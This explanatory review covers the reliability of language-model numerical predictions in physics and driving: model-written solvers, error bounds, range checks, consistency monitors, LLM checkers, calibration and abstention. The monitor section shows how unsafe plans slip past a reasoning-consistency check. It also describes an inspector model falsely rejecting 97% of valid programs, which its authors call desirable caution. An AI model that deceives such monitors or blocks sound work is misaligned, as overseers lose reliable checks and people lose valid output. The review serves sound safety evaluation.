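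This second use of a simulator is similar to having a language model rank forecasts from a numerical model. In both cases, the language model chooses between options, and a program calculates the numbers.

### When the model writes the solver

If no suitable simulation exists, a language model can write a solver, a program that calculates how a physical system changes from one moment to the next. The solver then does the arithmetic, so a slip like GPT-4o's is no longer likely. *WorldSolver* (Jiang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from 2026 on writing solvers.

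WorldSolver has 168 tasks based on research in computer graphics, including falling cloth, breaking dams, colliding balls and rising smoke. Each task gives the model a description of the scene, its shapes and physical parameters, and the code that draws it. The model has to choose the equations and write the code that solves them, without an existing physics engine.

A solver that fails to run scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the average of two parts. For the visual part, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol judges from 20 frames of the resulting video whether the expected events happen. For the physical part, a program checks the calculated motion against three to five rules, such as conservation of mass, balance of momentum and the rule that solid objects do not pass through each other. The models were not told which rules the program would check.

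| Model | Solvers that ran | Tasks with a score of at least 60% | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82% | 41% | 48.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79% | 37% | 46.7% |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 38% | 8% | 17.1% |

The other four models had average scores between 22.7% and 29.3%. Even for the two best models, about half of the solvers that ran scored below 60%, so a program that runs is weak evidence of correct physics.

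The tasks are much harder than calculating an acceleration. The models had 30 minutes per task, and their instructions allowed at most two rounds of corrections, based on reading the code. GPT-5.6 Sol used only about nine minutes on average. With more testing and revision, the models might have done much better. GPT-5.6 Sol also judged all the videos, including its own, but its visual scores agreed with human ratings about as well as those ratings agreed with each other.

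### Simulations that look right, and simulations that do nothing

Several solvers produced convincing videos of wrong physics. In one task, a sheet of cloth falls onto a sharp edge and a point. The solver by Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max showed the cloth draping and folding as expected, but in the underlying data, parts of the cloth had turned inside out and passed through the obstacles. In another task, Claude Opus 5 produced a realistic picture of an inflated rubber tube at rest, but the calculated forces on the rubber were far from balanced, so a real tube would have kept moving.

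GPT-5.6 Sol's simulation of colliding billiard balls scored 99.5% for appearance and 73.7% for physics. The balls did not overlap, and the forces between them cancelled, as they should. However, the change in total momentum did not match the external forces the solver recorded. The check does not show whether the motion was wrong or the solver recorded the forces incorrectly.

A wrong prediction can also pass physical checks, which is more troubling for anyone who relies on them. In one task, moving air should turn a wind turbine and leave a spiral of smoke behind it. In GPT-5.6 Sol's prediction, the turbine hardly moved, yet the prediction received a perfect physics score. The rules compared quantities that should balance, such as the torque on the rotor and the change in its rotation. When almost nothing happens, both quantities are close to zero, so they still balance.

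A stone arch collapsed in one simulation and stood in another, but the two simulations got nearly the same physics score. A collapsing arch can obey every law of mechanics. This collapse was wrong because the blocks, their arrangement and the friction between them should have kept the arch standing. Conservation laws rule out many wrong answers, but they do not determine which of the remaining answers fits the situation.

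### From the arithmetic to the equations

With a solver, errors can arise in setting up the calculation rather than in the arithmetic. In Wang and colleagues' car-following example, the model miscalculated the time to collision in one of five responses. If it had written a program to do the calculation, the division would have been correct every time, but the program might have divided by the wrong quantity.

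Suppose the program divides the gap by the follower's own speed instead of the closing speed, the mistake that turned 10 s into 1.3 s in the earlier example. Every run repeats this mistake, so a majority vote over five runs does not help. A vote among five separately written programs might help if most of them use the right formula.

Even the right equations can give impossible results if the program solves them badly. Most solvers move forward in small time steps, and the simplest method, called forward Euler, assumes that velocity and acceleration stay constant during each step. For a mass on a spring that oscillates at ω radians per second, this multiplies the energy by

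1 + ω² Δt²

at every step. With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01 s, the energy grows by 1% per step and reaches 2.7 times its original value after one second, although the equations themselves conserve energy. Huang and colleagues saw a related problem in their own simulator, which used this method. With a step of 0.001 s, it solved 92% of the projectile problems correctly, but with a step of 0.01 s, it solved only 48%.

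Errors in the equations can be worse than an occasional arithmetic slip because they affect every result. The programs GPT-5.2 wrote for the short-circuit experiment, for example, followed Ohm's law almost perfectly, but one produced a current far higher than the real circuit's.

However, an equation is easier to inspect than thousands of separate answers, and correcting it once corrects every later result. The difficulty is choosing tests that reveal the mistake. Checking the units would not expose the wrong time to collision, because dividing a distance by either the follower's speed or the closing speed gives a time. A test with a stationary car ahead would not expose it either, because the two speeds are then equal and both formulas give the same answer. A test with both cars at 15 m/s, 20 m apart, would expose it, because the gap never closes but the faulty program predicts a collision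 in 1.3 seconds.

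## When a model's number can be trusted in safety-relevant use

A predicted number can be trusted when there is evidence that harmful errors are rare enough for the intended use. An engineer who wants a rough first estimate and will redo the calculation can tolerate one bad answer in ten, but that error rate is too high for a car that acts on every answer.

### Why a low average error is not enough

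Suppose two models set a car's acceleration. One is always off by 0.06 m/s², while the other is exact 99% of the time and off by 6 m/s² otherwise. Both have a mean absolute error of 0.06 m/s². Passengers wouldn't notice the first model's errors, but the second would make the car brake or accelerate hard about once in a hundred decisions.

Root mean square error distinguishes these two models (0.06 against 0.6 m/s²). But a model that is always off by 0.6 m/s² would score the same as the second, and its errors would be far less dangerous.

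In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-7B had an average squared error of 33 on energy data. Every value could have missed by 5.7 standard deviations, or one value in a hundred could have missed by about 57 while the rest were as accurate as the model's direct answers. A grid operator would have to stop using the model in the first case, but could filter out the rare absurd values in the second.

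A safety test should therefore fix a harmful size of error in advance and count how often the model exceeds it.

### What a clean test record proves

If a model makes a harmful error with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the error rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

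Even if all 25 of DeepSeek V2.5's trajectories in the car-following study had been free of harmful errors, its true rate of such errors could have been as high as 11.3% at 95% confidence (the shortcut 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials, gives 12%). This upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one error and 6.3/*n* with two.

In Mohammad and colleagues' merging experiment, o3 had no collisions in 110 trials, which puts an upper bound of 2.7% on its collision rate. The human rate was 2.83%, so the result barely supports the claim that o3 collides less often than people do, and only if the human rate is exact.

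A small error rate can still mean frequent errors. In the ring-road simulation by Qi and Guan, the language model made two decisions a second for each car, or 7,200 an hour. At an error rate of 0.1%, it would make about seven errors an hour for each car. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without an error, or 25 minutes of driving at this pace. To show that errors occur less than once in 1,000 hours, a car would have to drive for 3,000 hours without one.

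The 3,000 decisions from one drive are not independent trials, because the state hardly changes from one half-second to the next. Data from 25 quiet minutes on one road may provide little evidence about any other situation. Errors can also cluster. Half a second of needless braking at 5 m/s² slows a car by 2.5 m/s. Seven such errors in a row would bring a car from 15 m/s to a standstill in traffic, while seven spread over an hour would be unpleasant.

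### Range checks and clipping

A range check rejects any number outside fixed limits, while clipping replaces it with the nearest limit. Both stop the most extreme values, as a kinematic layer does.

A limit check accepts any value within the limits, including an acceleration of −5 m/s² behind a car that is only slightly slower and the accelerations with which Gemini's cars crashed in the merging experiment.

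Clipping an impossible number to the nearest allowed value can also turn an obvious error into a dangerous one. Suppose the correct acceleration is −0.4 m/s² and a model writes −40. With limits of −8 and 4, clipping returns −8, which is emergency braking. An impossible number is a sign that the calculation went wrong, so the nearest allowed value isn't a reliable estimate either. It is safer to reject the model's number and switch to another method.

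A check can be stricter if it uses the state. A program could calculate the necessary braking and reject any prediction more than 2 m/s² harder than that, which would catch the −5 m/s² prediction. It would also reject justified braking for a hazard that the measurements leave out. This kind of check needs a formula that already gives roughly the right answer, which many tasks lack.

### A safety layer that checks one car at a time

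Qi and Guan's simulation had a much more elaborate safeguard. Software converted each speed change from the language model into an acceleration, then applied three levels of override for low speed, shrinking gaps and emergencies. It then limited the acceleration and how abruptly it could change.

Traffic still broke down into stop-and-go waves. When a standard car-following formula drove all 22 cars, they averaged 7.81 m/s and their speeds differed by less than 0.001 m/s. When the language model drove them, the average fell to 5.44 m/s and the standard deviation of their speeds rose to 2.12 m/s. Six model-driven cars among the 22 caused congestion in all ten runs, and five caused it in six of eleven runs.

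The model's decisions were inconsistent in ways that no limit would catch. At one moment, three cars were all travelling at 8.3 m/s with gaps of 5.0 to 5.5 m. The model told two of them to slow by 0.1 m/s and the third, which had the smallest gap, to speed up by 0.5 m/s. In 17.8% of decision cycles, at least one pair of cars in similar situations received opposite instructions. (That is a lenient measure, since 22 cars form 231 pairs.)

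Each of these changes was small and safe on its own. According to Qi and Guan, together they shrank some gaps until the safety layer braked, and the braking spread backwards from car to car. The layer responded correctly to each car's gap but did not account for the traffic as a whole.

The experiment does not fully separate the model's effect from the layer's. In the control runs with random noise, the formula drove the cars, so these runs do not show how the same layer would respond to small random speed changes from another source. Some of the instability may come from the layer's design.

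### Monitors that compare the reasoning with the plan

When a model writes out its reasoning, a second program can check whether the model's output matches it. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) tested such a check on 150 pairs of reasoning and trajectory from the driving model Alpamayo 1.5. In Manalu and colleagues' experiment, editing this model's reasoning changed its trajectory.

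The reasoning was often too unreliable to check against. Human annotators judged a third of the reasoning texts unreliable, usually because the text described something that was not in the scene, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. The texts were reliable in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases but only 16 of 42 lane-changing cases.

Yu and colleagues tested their monitors on the 100 pairs with reliable reasoning. In the best version, Claude Opus 5.5 compared the text with the trajectory's position relative to the lane. Without the lane information, an ordinary bend in the road could look like a swerve. This version found 21 of the 26 trajectories that did not match their text and wrongly flagged 4 of the other 74.

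The monitor was weaker as a safety alarm because it checks whether a trajectory matches its reasoning, not whether it is safe. Among the 100 trajectories, it flagged seven of the nine unsafe ones and 18 of the 91 safe ones. The two unsafe trajectories it missed matched their reasoning, so even a perfect consistency monitor would have passed them. On a separate set of 15 unsafe trajectories from hazardous scenes, the same version typically flagged seven.

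Nine cases are too few to give a precise detection rate, and the 95% confidence interval for seven detections runs from 40% to 97%. But two monitors that ignore the reasoning did worse. One of them, which raises an alarm when another road user is within two seconds' reach, flagged four of the nine and raised 33 false alarms.

False alarms would become a bigger problem in ordinary driving, where unsafe plans are rarer than in this benchmark. If one plan in 1,000 were unsafe and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 250 would be correct, and a car that stopped for every alarm would make little progress.

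The results also exclude the 50 pairs with unreliable reasoning, which contained another eight unsafe trajectories, a higher share than in the reliable group. A monitor in a moving car would have to handle such pairs too, because no annotator would have removed them first.

The −5 m/s² case would probably pass such a monitor, because the hard braking was consistent with the miscalculated time to collision. A program that recalculated the time to collision from the measurements would find the mistake.

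### Language models as checkers

Another option is to have a language model check for physical errors. In *LLM-Driven Design of Physics-Constrained Constitutive Models*, Tacke, Busch and colleagues (2026) used one copy of a model to write programs that predict how rubber, skin and brain tissue respond to stretching, and a second copy to check the programs against nine constraints. For example, stretching a material and letting it return must not create energy, and a material at rest must have no internal stress. Numerical tests on many simulated deformations then determined which programs actually met the constraints.

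The table shows how many of the approved programs passed all the tests.

| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No inspector | 90% | 47% |
| Inspector | 95% | 60% |
| Inspector that could run the numerical tests | 93% | 83% |

The unaided Claude inspector's rejections were far less reliable than its approvals. Of the programs it flagged as violating physics, 97% obeyed it. The flagged programs were as sound as the approved ones, so the flags gave no useful information about which programs were faulty. Tacke and colleagues describe the false rejections as desirable caution, but even a cautious inspector should flag bad programs more often than good ones.

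Filtering therefore doesn't easily explain the rise from 90% to 95%. The writing model may have improved its programs in response to the criticism, or the rise may be due to chance, since each figure covers about 120 programs and the difference is only six. Only one flagged program violated a constraint, which implies that roughly 30 to 40 were flagged, an even smaller sample.

The Kimi inspector had the opposite weakness of approving many faulty programs, though 63% of the flags it raised without using the tests were correct. The faults it missed mostly involved the constraints that the same model found hardest to meet when writing programs, so a model used as a checker can miss the kinds of faults it tends to introduce as a writer.

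Access to the numerical tests helped Kimi most and made Claude's false flags much rarer. Where such tests exist, running all of them every time is simpler than asking a language model whether they are needed. The tests check only a sample of deformations, so a program that passes could still have a fault.

Many medical measurements have no such tests. In *PHYSDOX*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to review 683 plans for measuring signals from the body, such as heart rate, muscle activity and blood pressure. Experts had labelled each plan as valid, slightly flawed or fatally flawed. One fatally flawed plan sampled a muscle signal 500 times a second, but the signal contained frequencies up to 500 Hz, which require more than 1,000 samples a second to capture. Another kind of fatal flaw was claiming to measure blood pressure to within 0.01 mmHg without a cuff or calibration.

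A vote among three answers by DeepSeek V4 Flash had the best overall result, giving the right label 62.4% of the time. Labelling every plan "fatal" would have been right 55.2% of the time. The vote still missed 76 of the fatal flaws (20.2%). The model's answers didn't mention the problem in 41 of those cases, and described it as minor in the other 35.

The models also wrongly criticised about one valid plan in five. Giving them a report from a program that checks simple rules reduced these false alarms from 23.2% to 14.4%, but they then missed more fatal flaws. For example, GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 83.0% to 74.8%.

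Combining safeguards helps most when they miss different errors. Suppose a model makes seven errors an hour and two checks each catch 80% of them. If the checks fail independently, about 0.28 errors an hour get past both, compared with 1.4 if they miss the same errors. Independence is a risky assumption, because the −5 m/s² case would get past both a range check and a consistency monitor.

### When a model's confidence should match its accuracy

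A user could avoid many errors if the model reliably indicated when its number was likely to be wrong. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Next-token training can produce such calibration as a by-product, and Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain how in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They measure confidence by asking the same question many times, grouping answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and taking the share of the largest group. Accelerations could be grouped by rounding to the nearest 1 m/s², so four answers of +1 out of five would mean a confidence of 80%.

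A model that is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them could lower its log loss by moving some probability away from the answers it rates most likely. If each question has only two possible answers, lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the average loss from 0.696 to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss.

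The next assumption is that pretraining has already made every such adjustment that is easy to learn. This is plausible, since training is meant to lower the loss, but the cited proof covers only a weaker version.

The last step concerns which adjustments are easy. To make "Paris" less likely, a model has to change the probability of the first word it writes. Before it starts writing, it therefore has to predict how likely its answer is to be "Paris", but not whether "Paris" is correct. Here too, the researchers prove a related but weaker result.

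Reasoning text interferes with the last step. When a model works out a time to collision over several lines, it may be unable to predict at the first word which acceleration it will reach.

Reinforcement learning distorts a model's probabilities during training, because it replaces log loss with a reward. Suppose one answer is right 60% of the time and another is right the other 40%. Log loss is lowest if the model gives the first answer with probability 0.6. If each correct answer gets a reward of 1 and the model gives the first answer with probability *q*, its average reward is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q). This is highest at q = 1, so the model learns to give the first answer every time. Its samples then suggest 100% confidence in an answer that is right only 60% of the time.

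Experiments on four sets of questions, with models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, agreed with these predictions. Only models that had no training after pretraining and answered without reasoning were reliably well calibrated. Current chat models have gone through reinforcement learning and usually reason before answering, so the theory gives no reason to expect good calibration from them.

The work by Nakkiran and colleagues also gives little assurance about unusual prompts, because they assume that the test questions resemble a reasonably large part of the training data. That may be true of trivia questions, but text that lists speeds and gaps and then gives an acceleration is probably rare.

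### Intervals that are far too narrow

Users can also ask the model for a range. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models for 400 statistics about health, personality and jobs, each with an interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The questions were about specific groups of people, and the answers did not appear word for word in published sources.

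The models' 95% intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its settings. Even at 44%, they missed about eleven times as often as they should have. Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the true value 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

More reasoning did not consistently improve the predictions. Across all the reasoning models, a higher effort setting widened the intervals relative to the estimates but had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often the intervals contained the true value.

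The medical questions were especially difficult. For percentages from a US health survey, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%. Always guessing 50% would have been closer on about four in ten of these questions. The models did very well on rare conditions and much worse on common ones, so they seem to fall back on low numbers when unsure.

All these percentages lie between 0 and 100, so a range check would accept them all. An error in a population statistic is less dangerous than an error in one patient's dose, but a clinic that used these estimates to plan its supplies could order less than half of what it needed.

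### Reasoning and overconfidence

A third source of confidence is the probability the model gives to the tokens of its answer. This probability is often misleading when the model reasons before answering. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found this in *The Cost of Reasoning* with models that answer questions about images. The reasoning text usually contains the answer already, so the answer tokens are easy to predict whether or not the answer is right.

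To test this explanation, the team masked every mention of the final answer in Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning, then recalculated the answer's probability. They measured how well the probability separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.141 with the original reasoning and 0.475 with the answer masked. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. Without any reasoning, the score was 0.498.

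Agreement between samples remained much more reliable as a measure of confidence. Welch and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the majority as the confidence. They calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Reasoning reduced this gap in all sixteen combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison. For Qwen3-VL-8B on visual mathematics problems, it fell from 0.242 to 0.135.

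This seems to contradict Nakkiran and colleagues, who also measured confidence by sampling but found that reasoning damages calibration. The results probably differ because their comparison included models straight after pretraining, which were well calibrated without reasoning. Welch and colleagues tested models that had been trained further, and without reasoning these often gave nearly the same answer every time. On one difficult dataset, Gemma3-4B was right about 19% of the time, and its calibration error implies that around 94% of its samples agreed. With reasoning, agreement fell to about 75%, which made the model less overconfident, though it was still far too confident.

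In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026), Hiremath and Hiremath argue that a model's confidence becomes less reliable once it reasons beyond a certain length. But their evidence on length comes from only one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 47 trick questions. Instead of rising as predicted, the calibration error fell from 0.104 with light reasoning to 0.050 with medium and 0.015 with heavy reasoning. They also report that average confidence exceeded accuracy by more than 0.25 at every length. The calibration error can never be smaller than that difference, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right if they cover the same answers.

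When a model's answers agree, they are more likely to be correct, but they can still be wrong. In the PHYSDOX experiment, DeepSeek V4 Flash's three answers agreed on 335 plans, and 79.7% of those labels were correct, compared with 45.7% for the rest.

### Conformal prediction

If a model's intervals are too narrow by a consistent factor, past errors can show how much to widen them. Conformal prediction does this with a guarantee. It needs a set of *n* calibration cases with known true values. In the version that Hobor and colleagues used, each case gets a score

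sᵢ = |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / σᵢ

where *yᵢ* is the true value, *ŷᵢ* the model's estimate and *σᵢ* the width of its stated interval. For 95% coverage, the method sorts the scores and takes the one at position 0.95 × (n + 1), rounded up. With *q* for that score, the interval for a new case is

ŷ ± qσ

With 30 calibration cases, the position is 0.95 × 31 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, so *q* is the largest score. If the new case is just like the others, each of the 31 scores has a 1/31 chance of being the largest, including the new one, so the interval contains the true value at least 96.8% of the time. The argument works for any model, however bad its estimates are.

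In the elicitation study, correcting the intervals brought coverage close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and dataset, but it also made the intervals wider. Suppose a model predicts an acceleration of −1 m/s² with a stated width of 1 m/s², and *q* is 4. The corrected interval runs from −5 to +3 m/s², which covers everything from hard braking to brisk acceleration. This interval reflects the uncertainty in the prediction, but it is too wide to use for deciding whether the car should brake or accelerate.

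The guarantee covers the average over all cases, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of case. If 10% of situations are emergencies, intervals that are always right in ordinary traffic but right only half the time in emergencies still have 95% coverage overall. A developer can calibrate emergencies separately, but this takes at least 19 recorded emergencies for a 95% guarantee and 999 for 99.9%. With fewer, the required position lies beyond the largest score, so no finite interval has the guarantee.

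An interval with 95% coverage does not limit how far outside it a missed value can lie. At two decisions a second, it also allows 360 misses an hour.

The guarantee depends on a condition called exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case were equally likely to come in any order. This condition fails when a car moves from dry roads to ice, or when a company updates the language model behind its service. Successive moments of one drive also violate it, because they resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration cases. A model that controls a car also changes the conditions it encounters. If it follows other cars too closely, it will encounter short gaps that careful drivers in the calibration data rarely faced.

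### Declining to answer

A model that is unsure can abstain. The usual rule is to accept an answer only if the model's confidence in it is at least some threshold τ. Raising τ leaves fewer answers, and if the confidence is informative, a smaller share of them are wrong. For DeepSeek V4 Flash on PHYSDOX, accepting only unanimous labels would cut the error rate from 37.6% to 20.3% but leave half the plans without a label.

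Confidence measures can differ greatly in how well they separate right answers from wrong ones. Welch and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason on visual mathematics problems and found that agreement scored 0.767. A measure based on the uncertainty of the answer tokens scored −0.056, slightly worse than rejecting answers at random.

Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. With a small reasoning budget, DeepSeek's reasoning model used up the budget before giving a usable answer on 88.8% of Hobor and colleagues' questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%, compared with 24.2% when a larger budget let it answer every question. The questions it answered with the small budget were probably the easier ones. An error rate therefore means little without the share of cases that the model answered.

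Whether models learn to abstain depends on how developers score them. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess can only help, which is why Kalai and colleagues argue that scoring for accuracy encourages errors. A different rule gives zero points for abstaining and takes away t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then gains on average

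p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points, and the model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. With t = 0.999, a wrong answer costs 999 points.

The rule works only if the model can distinguish 99.9% from 99%, and checking this takes thousands of cases, by the same 3/n calculation as before. The penalty also has to reflect the size of the error, so an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s² should carry a smaller penalty than one of 6 m/s².

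When a language model controls a physical system, a fallback controller must take over whenever the model abstains. A car, for example, always needs an acceleration value. The Intelligent Driver Model is one candidate for the fallback, since it had no collisions in Wang and colleagues' tests. The fallback must be reliable in the situations that are hardest for the language model, and any harmful errors it makes there count towards the whole system's error rate.
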